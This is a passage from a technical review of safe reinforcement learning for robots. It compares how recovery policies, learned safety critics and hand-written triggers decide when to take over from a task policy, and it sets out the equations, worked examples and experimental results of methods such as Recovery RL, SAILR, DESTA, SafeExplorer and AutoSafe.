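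Suppose one sequence has estimated risks of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30, and another has 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. A policy that minimises the immediate estimate chooses the first, while the planner chooses the second because its total is 0.50 rather than 0.90. Planning is useful mainly because the critic is only approximate, and a total over several states depends less on any one bad estimate. If the critic were perfect, the first number in each sequence would already reflect the danger that follows, so looking ahead would help less. Planning also requires learning a dynamics model and far more computation per action.

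### Six simulations and a surgical robot

The team tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. In three of them, a point moved around obstacles or through a maze in two dimensions. In a fourth, the agent saw a maze only as images. In the other two, a gripper had to pull a red block out from among others without tipping any of them by 15 degrees or more. In one of these, it also had to avoid a second arm that swept back and forth.

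The five comparison methods all kept a single policy. One subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. The other four used the safety critic to change how the policy learned, for example by adding the estimated risk to its training loss with an adjustable weight. One of these four, SQRL, also discarded actions whose estimated risk exceeded the threshold and drew new ones until one passed. The team gave these four methods the same critic architecture and the same recorded violations as Recovery RL, so the comparison mostly measures how best to use a critic. It is not entirely neutral, because the team tuned $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ for Recovery RL and reused those values for the others, though it tuned the other methods' penalty weights separately.

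The main measure was

$$\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{violations}+1}$$

with both counts accumulated over training. The added ones prevent division by zero. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation.

The ratio of successes to violations, with one added to each count, is convenient for comparing methods that trade safety against progress, but very different agents can have the same score. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, and so does one with 9 successes and no violations. If each violation destroys an expensive robot arm, the second agent is far better. The score is very sensitive when violations are rare, since the first one cuts it in half. It also leaves out violations that occurred while the recorded data was being collected.

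The separate counts of successes and violations ease the first concern. In every simulated task except the one with the moving arm, Recovery RL had about as many successes as the next best method, or more. It was also among the methods with the fewest violations in every task, and most of its advantage in the ratio came from having fewer violations.

In the block tasks, Recovery RL clearly beat the other methods when its recovery policy used planning, but it performed much worse with a model-free recovery policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic. In the navigation tasks, both versions beat the other methods.

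The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose cable-driven arms are imprecise, delicate and expensive. The arm had to come within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL scored about three times better than the next best method. However, each method had only three runs, and the test included only one of the five comparison methods, plus an agent that ignored safety. The robot also used the model-free recovery policy, the version that had performed poorly with the blocks.

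### Was the recovery policy already in control?

A violation can happen because the critic failed to predict it or because the recovery policy failed to prevent it after the critic predicted it. To tell these cases apart, Thananjeyan and colleagues checked how often the recovery policy was active when a violation occurred. In the two simplest navigation tasks, violations were too rare for the check to be very informative. The other results were as follows.

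| Task | Model-free recovery | Recovery by planning |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen as images | 72% | 58% |
| Block extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Block extraction with moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | Not tested |

In most simulated tasks, the critic usually recognised the danger but the recovery policy could not avert it. The figures do not show which component was at fault, because a late warning also counts as a failure of the recovery policy. The team suggests that where recovery is hard to learn, the critic's warning could be used to call a human supervisor instead.

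That suggestion would not have helped on the surgical robot, because none of its violations happened during a takeover. A supervisor who relied on the trigger would have had no warning of them. The critic had to judge danger from images, and all its mistakes were failures to detect danger.

Later work has concentrated on this kind of error. *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains its critic with an asymmetric loss designed to make it less likely to rate unsafe states as safe. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, keep the Bellman equation of Recovery RL but also have the recovery policy take over when the critic was trained on too little data like the proposed action. Their recovery policy learns from retreats that a human performed by remote control, because experimenting close to failure could damage the robot.

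Shithil and Liu tested the extra trigger on a real arm that plugs in a USB connector. Over a three-hour training session, the arm averaged 15 unsafe events with the trigger and 32 without it. SERL, which had no recovery policy, averaged 56. Final success was also higher with the extra trigger, at 83% against 66%, so the additional takeovers did not prevent learning. These averages come from three sessions per method. The extra trigger helped much less in a simulated task of carrying a nut and fitting it onto a peg, where it reduced unsafe events from 360 to 310.

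### A hand-written trigger for a walking robot

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used existing engineering knowledge of how legged robots move instead of a learned safety critic. They object that a neural network is not guaranteed to warn correctly in states it has never seen.

Their trigger is a list of limits. For a simulated Laikago, a four-legged robot weighing 24 kg, the recovery policy takes over if any of these conditions holds:

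- The body is lower than 0.4 m or higher than 0.55 m.
- The body rolls or pitches by more than 0.26 radians, about 15 degrees.
- The sideways speed or the rate of roll exceeds 0.5.

The team started from a theory of which pushes a legged robot can absorb, then adjusted the limits on a real robot while a random policy controlled it. They defined a fall as a body height below 0.1 m, so the trigger left a wide margin. This margin is necessary because the trigger uses only the current state and cannot block an action in advance.

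Yang and colleagues use a different rule to end a takeover. Their algorithm uses a simplified linear model of the body's motion to predict the robot's states over the next $w$ steps under the task policy, and it returns control to the task policy only if none of those states would set off the trigger. One step lasts 0.016 seconds, so the default of $w=10$ covers 0.16 seconds. If the recovery policy gave up control as soon as the robot was back within the limits, the task policy might push it straight out again, and control would keep switching between the two.

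In simulation, the recovery policy was a neural network trained beforehand to keep the robot standing still at the right height while random forces disturbed it. The network stayed fixed during task training. On the real robot, a model predictive controller, which uses a model of the dynamics to compute motor torques, worked better. The team had tuned this controller in simulation, and they suggest it transferred better because it had fewer adjustable parameters.

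A similar controller also ran beneath the task policy, which set only quantities such as stepping frequency and foot position. The robot could therefore already take steps before the task policy was trained, even where the team describes that policy as trained from scratch.

### Fewer falls in simulation

The simulated robot learned four skills: walking with little energy, walking with its left and right feet close together (catwalk), balancing on two diagonally opposite legs, and pacing, in which the legs on the same side move together. On average, it fell 48.6% less often than with the comparison methods, while earning similar or higher rewards.

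The robot still fell many times during training. Out of 13,600 training trajectories, 2.46% ended in a fall in the catwalk, 7.19% in two-leg balance and 9.50% (about 1,290 falls) in pacing. The takeovers contributed to the falls in pacing because the recovery policy used a different gait, and the sudden change made the robot wobble.

The catwalk experiments tested the parts of the method separately:

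| Version | Falls | Uses of recovery | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 10 steps of look-ahead (default) | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 20 steps of look-ahead | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| 10 steps, strictest speed limits | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Without look-ahead, the robot fell almost as often as with Recovery RL. Most of the safety benefit came from keeping the recovery policy in control for longer. Increasing the look-ahead from zero to 20 steps reduced falls by 63% and the reward by about 6%. Halving the speed limits in the trigger was a much worse trade-off, because it prevented only 60 falls and reduced the reward by more than half.

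Recovery RL had the most takeovers and the most falls in this comparison, which suggests that its critic often triggered takeovers at the wrong times. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training the critic with a policy that deliberately sought falls. The critic therefore learned the risk of following that policy rather than the risk of following the task policy. The result is evidence against using a critic trained this way on this robot, but a critic trained on better data might have done better.

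The paper also has a theorem about the effect of an inaccurate dynamics model. The theorem assumes linear dynamics and bounds how far the robot strays from a target path, compared with a planner that knows the true dynamics. It does not bound the number of falls.

### Learning to walk on the real robot

The physical tests covered three of the four skills on a Unitree A1, a 12.7 kg robot. The robot did not fall during 45 minutes of training on the energy-saving gait or 29 minutes on the catwalk. It did fall during 28 minutes of training on two-leg balance, for which the team had pre-trained the task policy in simulation. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022), a Google research blog post, reports four falls.

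The robot learned to walk with 34% less energy than its standard trot and to place its feet 40.9% closer together than normal. In two-leg balance, it managed up to four hops. The policy trained only in simulation managed two, although the blog reports one.

Use of the recovery controller fell from 20% of steps to almost none in the energy-saving gait, but only from about 82.5% to 67.5% in two-leg balance. This may be partly because the controller recovers by putting the two lifted feet back on the ground, which undoes the two-leg stance the task policy has to learn.

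Yang and colleagues turned off look-ahead in these tests because the onboard computation was too slow, and instead let each takeover last one second. The tests therefore do not show that look-ahead works on hardware. They also do not include a full comparison with other methods, because the robot fell under the methods without a recovery policy before it could collect the ten trajectories needed for one update. With Recovery RL, the robot did not fall during the first catwalk update, but the recovery policy was in control for 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% with the new trigger.

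The recovery controller kept the robot from falling but did not return it to its starting position after each episode. The robot walked back automatically, so it could train without a person to carry it.

### When the recovery policy often fails

The recovery policies in these experiments usually worked. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a recovery policy is less reliable. It adapted the training rules of Recovery RL and of Yang and colleagues to PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, and gave both adaptations the same trigger and the same fixed recovery policy. In replays from states where takeovers had begun, the recovery policy succeeded 97 to 100% of the time on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Go1, but only 70 to 91% of the time on a third, Ant.

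The table gives the average number of falls over a full training run, with ten seeds. CPO is a constrained single-policy method.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Adapted Recovery RL | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| Adapted method of Yang and colleagues | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |

Both adaptations reduced falls by at least two thirds where recovery was reliable, but increased falls on Ant. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a cycle in which the agent keeps returning to unsafe states, recovery keeps failing, and the task policy never learns to avoid those states. CPO had far fewer falls than either adaptation on HalfCheetah and Ant but was the worst of the four on Go1, so a second policy did not consistently help.

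These adaptations differ from the original algorithms. Recovery RL in particular was designed for off-policy learning, and the new trigger replaced its safety critic. The unreliable recovery policy also only partly explains the Ant results, because Daneshmand and colleagues' method used the same recovery policy and averaged 866 falls. The methods differed in how the task policy learned from the takeovers.

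A recovery policy that is too weak does more harm than good. On another simulated robot, Walker2D, some weak recovery controllers led to roughly three times as many falls as PPO alone and ruined task learning. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a controller keeps the robot from falling before training the task policy with it.

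## How the system decides when to take over

A trigger can raise a false alarm and block a harmless action, so the task policy loses practice, or it can miss a danger and let a harmful action through, so the robot may fall. Triggers differ in how often they make each error and in what the designer must supply, which might be a trusted recovery policy, a map of the safe states, or just a penalty for taking over.

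### A fixed limit on estimated risk

Leave No Trace and Recovery RL compare a learned estimate with a fixed threshold. They need little advance knowledge because the agent learns the estimate from experience. But a stricter threshold blocks more harmless actions as well as more dangerous ones. For example, with a risk threshold of 0.2, the robot takes a dangerous stride that the critic rates at 0.15. A threshold of 0.1 would block that stride, but also every harmless action rated between 0.1 and 0.2. Only a more accurate critic can reduce both errors together.

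If the trigger misses a danger, the robot takes the action and may fall. The fall enters the training data and raises the estimated risk, so these errors tend to be corrected. False alarms can last much longer. If the trigger blocks a harmless action every time, the robot never collects data showing that the action is harmless, and the estimate improves only if the network generalises from similar actions. This may be why only the optimistic ensemble explored efficiently in Eysenbach and colleagues' gridworld.

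Risk estimates can also be unreliable in unfamiliar states. A neural network produces a number for any input, and a risk of 0.05 looks the same whether it is based on a thousand examples or none. Defences include using ensembles, applying Shithil and Liu's data-coverage check, and biasing the critic itself.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a safety critic to overestimate the probability of failure. They adapted conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from recorded data that deliberately undervalues actions the data do not cover. For risk, the bias has to go the other way. Their loss is

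$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

where $D$ is the stored experience, $\pi$ is the current task policy and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bias. The squared error is the usual one, with a Bellman target like the one in Recovery RL. The first part lowers the estimates for recorded actions and raises them for the actions that the policy would choose now.

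If the critic is a simple table, setting the derivative to zero shows the size of the bias. An action that the policy chooses with probability $\pi(a|s)$, and that makes up a share $\beta(a|s)$ of the data in that state, has its estimate shifted by

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right)$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, an action that the policy chooses 40% of the time but that makes up only 10% of the data gets an estimate 0.3 above its target. An action that the policy chooses 10% of the time and that makes up 20% of the data gets an estimate 0.05 below its target. The critic therefore overestimates the average over the policy's actions, though not every individual action, and new behaviour looks dangerous until the robot has tried it often enough.

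This method uses only the task policy. If an action's estimate exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$, the agent draws another from that policy, up to 100 times. If none passes, it executes the one with the lowest estimate. Not needing a second policy saves the designer some work, but the robot can step back from the ledge only if the task policy sometimes produces that action.

The threshold also moves during training:

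$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\big(\chi-\hat V_C\big)$$

Here $\chi$ is the failure probability the designer allows, and $\hat V_C$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\chi=0.1$ and a recent failure rate of 4%, the threshold is 0.0006. At a failure rate of 10% it drops to zero. Even with no failures it would be only 0.001, and a neural network's estimates are rarely that precise. The rule may often amount to picking the least risky of 100 proposals.

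Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each updated policy fails with a probability of at most

$$\chi+\zeta+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\zeta$ is sampling error, $\Delta$ is the amount of overestimation, $\delta$ limits how far one update may change the policy, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in risk that the new policy's choice of action makes in any state. Overestimation tightens the bound, and so do small updates. The term containing $\epsilon_C$ is hard to control, though. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$ it equals about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$, so unless the other terms offset it, the bound says nothing once $\epsilon_C$ exceeds about 0.0007.

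The experimental evidence is stronger. In five simulated robot tasks, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods. As with other learned triggers, some failures remain because an agent that starts with no data has to learn from them.

### Comparing the action with the alternative

A fixed threshold ignores whether a takeover would help. SAILR, the method of Wagener and colleagues, starts a takeover only when the proposed action is clearly riskier than what the recovery policy would do:

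$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta$$

$\mu$ is the recovery policy. The first term estimates the discounted probability of a violation if the agent takes action $a$ and the recovery policy acts from then on. The second term estimates the same probability when the recovery policy also chooses the first action. The difference is an advantage, computed from costs instead of rewards, and $\eta$ is the threshold.

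The table compares this rule with a fixed risk threshold in two situations on the platform. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Risk under the recovery policy | Risk of the proposed action | Fixed risk threshold of 0.2 | Advantage threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already off balance | 0.30 | 0.32 | Takeover | No takeover |
| On firm ground | 0.02 | 0.15 | No takeover | Takeover |

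When the robot is off balance, a takeover would reduce the risk by only 0.02, and the task policy would lose a chance to practise. On firm ground, a takeover would remove nearly all the risk, yet the fixed threshold allows the action because its risk, 0.15, is below the 0.2 limit. If the recovery policy is certain to fail, a fixed threshold still gives it control, while the advantage rule leaves control with the task policy, which might avoid failure.

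If $\eta$ is zero or more, the advantage rule also never blocks every action. The action with the lowest estimated risk always passes, because it cannot be worse than the recovery policy's own choice. With a fixed threshold, every action in a bad state may fail the test, and then the recovery policy takes over no matter what the task policy proposes. Wagener and colleagues note that their argument does not cover recovery policies with actions that the task policy lacks, such as a kill switch. In that case, the designer must assume that the task policy has an acceptable alternative.

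However, the rule needs an estimate of risk under a specific recovery policy, which is easiest to obtain if that policy exists before training. If the critic overestimates every risk in a state by 0.15, the error cancels in the subtraction, whereas a fixed threshold might raise a false alarm. Unrelated errors can add up, so if each estimate can be off by 0.05, the difference can be off by 0.10, which is twice the threshold in the example.

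### How much risk the advantage rule allows

Wagener and colleagues prove a limit on the mixed policy's risk for any rule that meets a condition they call $\sigma$-admissibility. In every safe state and for every action, the estimate must lie between 0 and $\gamma$ and satisfy

$$\bar Q(s,a)+\sigma\ \ge\ c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar Q(s',\mu)\big]$$

where $c$ is the cost of a violation. The estimate for an action may fall short of the discounted risk one step later by at most $\sigma$. Suppose the critic rates a stride at 0.10, but the stride lands the robot where the recovery policy's risk is 0.20 on average. With $\gamma=0.9$ the right side is 0.18, so $\sigma$ must be at least 0.08. A rule with $\sigma=0$ is simply called admissible. An estimate can be too high and still meet the condition, provided the estimates remain consistent from one step to the next.

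For any task policy, the mixed policy $\pi'$ then satisfies

$$\bar V^{\pi'}(d_0)\ \le\ \bar Q(d_0,\mu)+\frac{\min\{\sigma+\eta,\ 2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma}$$

The mixed policy's risk equals the recovery policy's risk plus the discounted sum of the advantages of all the actions taken. When the estimates are exact, the trigger keeps each executed proposal's advantage at or below $\eta$. The recovery policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero, and the discount weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the mixed policy's risk exceeds the recovery policy's by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\eta=0$, the mixed policy is at least as safe as the recovery policy, even if the task policy acts at random. The recovery policy has to be safe only from the starting states.

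The guarantee weakens quickly as the numbers become less ideal. At $\gamma=0.99$, a threshold of 0.05 adds 5 to the bound, which makes it meaningless as a limit on a probability. To add no more than 0.05, the threshold must be at most 0.0005. Errors in the critic matter just as much. If an otherwise admissible critic can be wrong by 0.01 on any action, $\sigma$ rises to 0.0199 and the bound by 1.99. Each step of planning ahead multiplies $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, so halving it at $\gamma=0.99$ takes 69 steps. In the paper's own small illustration, $\gamma=0.9$, $\sigma=0.25$ and $\eta=0.05$ add 3 to the bound.

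The true risk can be far below these figures because most actions do not use the whole allowance. The theorem is most useful for identifying what to reduce. It certifies a real system only if the threshold is close to zero and the estimates are very accurate.

### A safe region that grows on a schedule

A designer who can describe the safe states doesn't need a critic at all. In SafeExplorer, Daneshmand and colleagues define the safe region as

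$$\mathcal{R}(d)=\{s:\mathcal{D}(s)\le d\}$$

where $\mathcal{D}(s)$ measures how far the robot's height and tilt are from normal upright standing. The task policy acts inside the region and the recovery policy acts outside it. The radius $d$ starts at a small value and grows by the same amount after every training update. At first the recovery policy catches the robot while it is still almost upright. Later the task policy has room for movements that a tight limit would forbid.

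This trigger does not rely on a learned estimate that could be wrong in an unfamiliar state, but height and tilt give an incomplete picture of danger. A robot that leans on purpose can momentarily have the same height and tilt as one that is toppling fast. The trigger treats both the same, so it either raises a false alarm for the first or misses the danger to the second, depending on whether those values fall outside or inside the region. Like the trigger of Yang and colleagues, it does not use the proposed action.

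The radius depends only on the number of updates, so it grows whether or not the task policy has improved. In Leave No Trace, the permitted region is meant to grow only as the reset policy gets better at returning. Still, on Ant, the robot with the least reliable recovery policy, increasing the radius steadily earned more reward than increasing it logarithmically, increasing it in steps or keeping it constant.

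Daneshmand and colleagues set the final radius by hand for each robot and did not search systematically for the best value. They checked that takeovers became rarer during training, but this check is fairly weak, because a larger region makes takeovers rarer even if the task policy has learned nothing.

### Learning when to intervene

Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *DESTA*, have the system learn the decision to intervene. They train three policies. One does the task, one chooses safe actions, and one outputs only 0 (let the task policy act) or 1 (take over). The two safety policies share an objective:

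$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(-L_t-c\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{takeover at }t\}\big)\right]$$

$L_t$ measures violations at step $t$, and $c$ is a fixed penalty for each step of takeover. Without the penalty, the second policy would lose nothing by controlling the robot all the time.

Mguni and colleagues show that the best rule is to take over exactly when the expected reduction in future violations is worth the charge. They call this the obstacle condition. If a violation counts as 1 and $c=0.05$, this gives the same decisions as the advantage rule in both situations in the table, since a takeover reduces expected violations by 0.02 in one and 0.13 in the other. But SAILR's estimate assumes that the recovery policy keeps control afterward, while DESTA's allows for the task policy's return and further takeovers.

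The designer supplies a violation signal and a penalty, but no safe controller, dynamics model or map of unsafe states. However, an untrained trigger offers no protection. The trigger's inputs are also unclear. The paper describes it as receiving both proposed actions before it decides, but the printed algorithm gives it only the state. With only the state, the trigger cannot distinguish a safe proposal from a dangerous one.

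In principle, the system doesn't need a separate intervention policy, because it could use the obstacle condition to decide when to intervene by comparing two learned values at every step. But training became unstable when the team tried to learn the values and the rule together, so they used a standard algorithm to train a separate policy for the decision. Their convergence proofs cover a form of Q-learning with a table or a linear approximation, and offer little assurance that three neural networks learning at once will converge.

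The trigger learned sensible behaviour in small environments. On Frozen Lake, a grid with dangerous squares, moving down from the start led into danger. The takeovers clustered in the upper left of the grid, and at the first step they steered the agent right. On Lunar Lander, where drifting too far sideways counted as a violation, DESTA had the lowest safety cost of the methods tested, over five seeds. All the competing methods used a single policy, so the results support having a second policy but do not show that a learned trigger works better than a threshold.

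### A threshold that follows recent takeovers

In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adjust the trigger based on how often it has fired. Their simulated car learns to change lanes on a highway. The second policy is a "teacher" trained beforehand in a simpler traffic environment, and they don't assume it is an expert.

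The safety signal is a cost that rises as the gap to another vehicle falls below 1.2 seconds of travel. At 25 metres per second the safe gap is 30 metres, so a gap of 15 metres gives a cost of 0.5. The teacher takes over when the cost at the previous step exceeded a threshold $\tau$. The trigger therefore responds only after the gap is too small, and cannot block the action that caused this.

After each round of training, the threshold changes as follows:

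$$\tau_{\text{new}}=\tau+\kappa\,(r^*-\hat r)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the recent share of steps under the teacher's control, $r^*$ is a reference share, and $\kappa$ is 0.5. The algorithm keeps the threshold $\tau$ between zero and a maximum. With a reference share of 10%, a recent share of 4% raises the threshold by 0.03, and a recent share of 30% lowers it by 0.10.

This adjustment amplifies deviations from the reference level, whereas a thermostat corrects them. When the teacher has been in control too often, the threshold falls and takeovers become even more frequent. The task policy can break this cycle only by driving more safely. When takeovers are rare, the threshold rises and they become rarer. That is reasonable if the task policy has improved, but a high threshold also makes takeovers rare. If the policy later gets somewhat worse, the teacher's share of control may therefore stay below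 the reference level.

Huang and colleagues report a 75% lower crash ratio and a 6.9% higher average speed than a single-policy method with a safety constraint. The full method also changes how the task policy learns from the teacher's data, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the trigger. The paper's theorem bounds how far the mixed policy's return can differ from the teacher's, and the team states that it claims no formal guarantee of safety.

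### Rapid switching at the boundary

If a takeover ends as soon as the robot is back within the limits, the task policy may push it straight out again, a problem Yang and colleagues addressed with look-ahead. At 50 decisions per second, the two policies could trade control dozens of times a second, which would send jerky commands to a physical robot. Even a single switch can be a problem. Yang and colleagues saw the robot wobble when their recovery policy interrupted the pacing gait.

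Recovery RL and SAILR make a new decision at every step about whether to take over, so their rules don't prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth. SafeExplorer uses the same boundary for starting and ending a takeover. If the robot crosses back over it immediately after a recovery, the algorithm counts that recovery as a success and starts a new one. DESTA penalizes each step of a takeover, which makes takeovers rarer, but two separate one-step takeovers incur about the same penalty as one two-step takeover.

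One solution is to make takeovers longer, as look-ahead and the full resets in Leave No Trace both do. Huang and colleagues go further and leave the teacher in control until the episode ends. This limits each episode to one switch, but a near-failure early on ends the task policy's practice for that episode.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace the switch with a gradual blend. Their system, AutoSafe, executes

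$$\tilde a=(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on a safety margin $\tilde\Delta$, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

$$\lambda=\frac{e^{\,p(1-\tilde\Delta)}-1}{e^{\,p}-1}$$

The agent learns the sharpness $p$ along with the task. Halfway to the boundary, the safe action has a weight of 38% if $p=1$ but only 8% if $p=5$. At a margin of 0.1, the weights are 85% and 60%. Blending also reduces random exploration near danger, because it multiplies the variance of the task policy's actions by $(1-\lambda)^2$, which leaves only 1% of the variance at $\lambda=0.9$.

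Blending two safe actions can produce an unsafe one. If a robot is heading for a post, steering left and steering right may both be safe, while their average leads straight into the post. The paper's derivation rules out such cases by assuming that the safety margin changes roughly linearly between the two actions. As a backup, AutoSafe also has a hard trigger that sets $\lambda$ to 1, giving the safe policy full control, if the monitor detects an imminent violation.

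Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with hard switching between a task policy and a safe controller. The figures are averages over five seeds.

| Simulated task | Return, hard switching | Violations, hard switching | Return, AutoSafe | Violations, AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 384.5 | 0 | 477.7 | 0 |
| Glucose control | −124.0 | 0 | −131.2 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 17.5 | 50 | 740.8 | 0 |
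| Quadruped | 1,880.5 | 0.2 | 2,015.2 | 0 |

Most of the benefit is in learning, because hard switching already had almost no violations in three of the four tasks. The quadrotor was the only task where it both failed to learn and had many violations. On the quadruped, the difference in return is small compared with the variation between seeds.

A separate cart-pole experiment suggests why hard switching can hold back learning. The safe controller always steered the cart to the centre of the track, while the task policy had to reach a target up to 20 centimetres away. With hard switching and an off-centre target, the rate of takeovers stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and errors in the task policy's critic rose sharply. With blending, the agent relied less and less on the safe controller.

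The hard trigger probably matters as much as the blending. In the same tests, an earlier blending method without one averaged about 40 violations on the cart-pole, 961 on the quadruped and more than 47,000 on the quadrotor. Its agent adjusted the blending weight only to increase reward, and violations rose as the safe policy's share fell.

AutoSafe also ran on a physical cart-pole. A Raspberry Pi, a small and inexpensive computer, controlled the cart 50 times a second while a remote workstation updated the policy. Such a small computer can run the controller at this rate because blending needs no optimisation at each step. Over three runs, the agent improved at the task without unsafe behaviour, and the weight on the safe controller fell. However, the safe controller and the safety margin come from a model of the system's dynamics, and a cart-pole is one of the easiest systems to model.

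## Training the second policy before, during or across tasks

The second policy matters most at the start of training, when the task policy acts almost at random. If the second policy is also learned, it has had the least training at this point. Practising safely isn't enough to train it, because it can learn about danger only from data that include unsafe behaviour. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *MESA* that an agent needs many such examples to learn to be safe, but the more of them it generates, the less safe its training is.

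Some failures therefore have to happen somewhere. The training schedule largely decides where, and what the designer needs beforehand.

| Schedule | Needed before task training | Main weakness | Where early failures happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both policies learn together | Nothing | Each policy keeps changing what the other must deal with | In the task itself |
| Offline pretraining, then online updates | Recorded violations from the same environment | Early risk estimates reflect whatever behaviour produced the recordings | In supervised data collection |
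| Separate training, then freezing | A place where the robot can safely start from bad positions | The second policy cannot adapt to the task policy | In the separate training |
| Learning across successive learners | Ready-made takeovers and many learners | Every trial of a new schedule costs a full training run | In tests of earlier learners |
| Learning across environments | Records from related environments and a few from the new one | The new environment may differ too much from the old ones | On earlier robots, and in collecting the new records |

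### Both policies from nothing

Joint training, as in Leave No Trace, needs no earlier data or existing controller, and the second policy trains on exactly the states that the agent reaches. But the second policy offers almost no protection in the first episodes, so the early failures happen in the task itself.

Each policy also changes the other's starting states, since a reset starts wherever the task policy stopped and the next attempt at the task starts wherever the reset policy left the robot. Suppose the robot on the platform has learned to walk slowly, and the reset policy brings it back 95% of the time. With further training, the task policy switches to running, which earns more reward. Resets now start at a higher speed, from which perhaps 60% succeed, but the trigger's estimate is too high because it is still based mostly on slow walking. The trigger therefore lets the robot run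 until the data include enough failed resets to correct the estimate.

When the reset policy improves faster than the estimate, the estimate understates the policy's ability. The trigger then blocks actions from which the robot could now return, which wastes practice but doesn't cause falls.

The task policy's learning problem also changes during training. Thananjeyan and colleagues treat the recovery policy as a change to the environment's dynamics, since a blocked action leads wherever the recovery policy takes the robot. If the recovery policy is still learning, the same proposed action can lead to different results at different points in training, and older records no longer match the current dynamics. The instability that Mguni and colleagues encountered when they tried to learn their values and takeover rule together is probably related. Leave No Trace still learned its simulated tasks,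 but its method doesn't guarantee that the two policies will converge.

### Recording the violations first

Recovery RL moves most of the early failures into a separate stage of data collection. In the navigation tasks and on the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues started the agent in various parts of the workspace and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. In the block tasks, they guided the gripper towards the red block and added random noise to its movements when it got close, which made it likely to knock something over. The data did not have to include successes at the task, so a designer could also reuse data from other tasks in the same environment.

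These are still real violations, and in the surgical robot experiment they happened on a physical arm. The advantage is that a person can supervise them and decide how many are enough.

The team tested the value of this preparation by removing parts of the method on the block extraction task. Performance was much worse when the critic and the recovery policy were not pretrained, but it fell much less when they were pretrained and then not updated during task training. Without pretraining, the method is close to joint training from scratch, so this experiment is also fairly direct evidence about that schedule, though from only one simulated task.

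The main experiments on this task used 20,000 recorded transitions, but Recovery RL still performed well with 1,000. Its performance dropped significantly only when it had fewer than that.

A critic trained this way at first overestimates risk. If the robot in the recorded data always drives straight at a wall, a violation is certain from three steps away, and with a discount factor of 0.8 the critic learns a risk of about 0.51 there. A task policy that would turn away in time faces almost no risk at that point, but the recovery policy still takes over because the estimate exceeds a threshold of 0.3.

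Luo and colleagues, who use the same kind of critic, consider this desirable because the critic prevents violations early on and becomes less pessimistic as it gets data from the actual task policy. Yang and colleagues blamed the same mismatch for Recovery RL's poor results on their walking robot. Both accounts can be right, since pessimism helps only if the critic's risk estimates are high where violations are likely and later data lower them elsewhere.

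Online updates can lower the critic's risk estimate even if the robot never repeats the dangerous approach. The old transitions stay in the training data, but the target for each one now uses the current mixed policy's next action, which is to turn away from the wall. This works only if the critic's estimate for turning away is accurate, and recordings of head-on approaches contain few examples of turning away.

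This also affects how well the result about online updates generalizes. The team ran that experiment on block extraction, where the recorded behaviour already resembled the task because the gripper was moving toward the red block, though clumsily. Updates during the task may matter more when the recordings come from a robot that was deliberately made to crash.

### Training separately and then freezing

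Freezing the second policy removes one source of change while the task policy learns. In SafeExplorer, Daneshmand and colleagues trained each recovery policy before task training began and then left it unchanged, so a takeover from a given state always worked the same way.

The recovery policies were trained with soft actor-critic on the same simulated robots, with the rewards for moving forward or tracking a commanded speed switched off. The remaining reward favoured staying up, in most cases close to the normal posture. Each episode lasted at most 250 steps and began in a deliberately awkward position. The joints could be anywhere in most or all of their range, and the body could be tilted and close to the height that counts as a fall. For the four-legged Go1, roll and pitch varied by up to 18 degrees either way. During task training, the recovery policy used its average action, without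 the random variation that had helped it explore.

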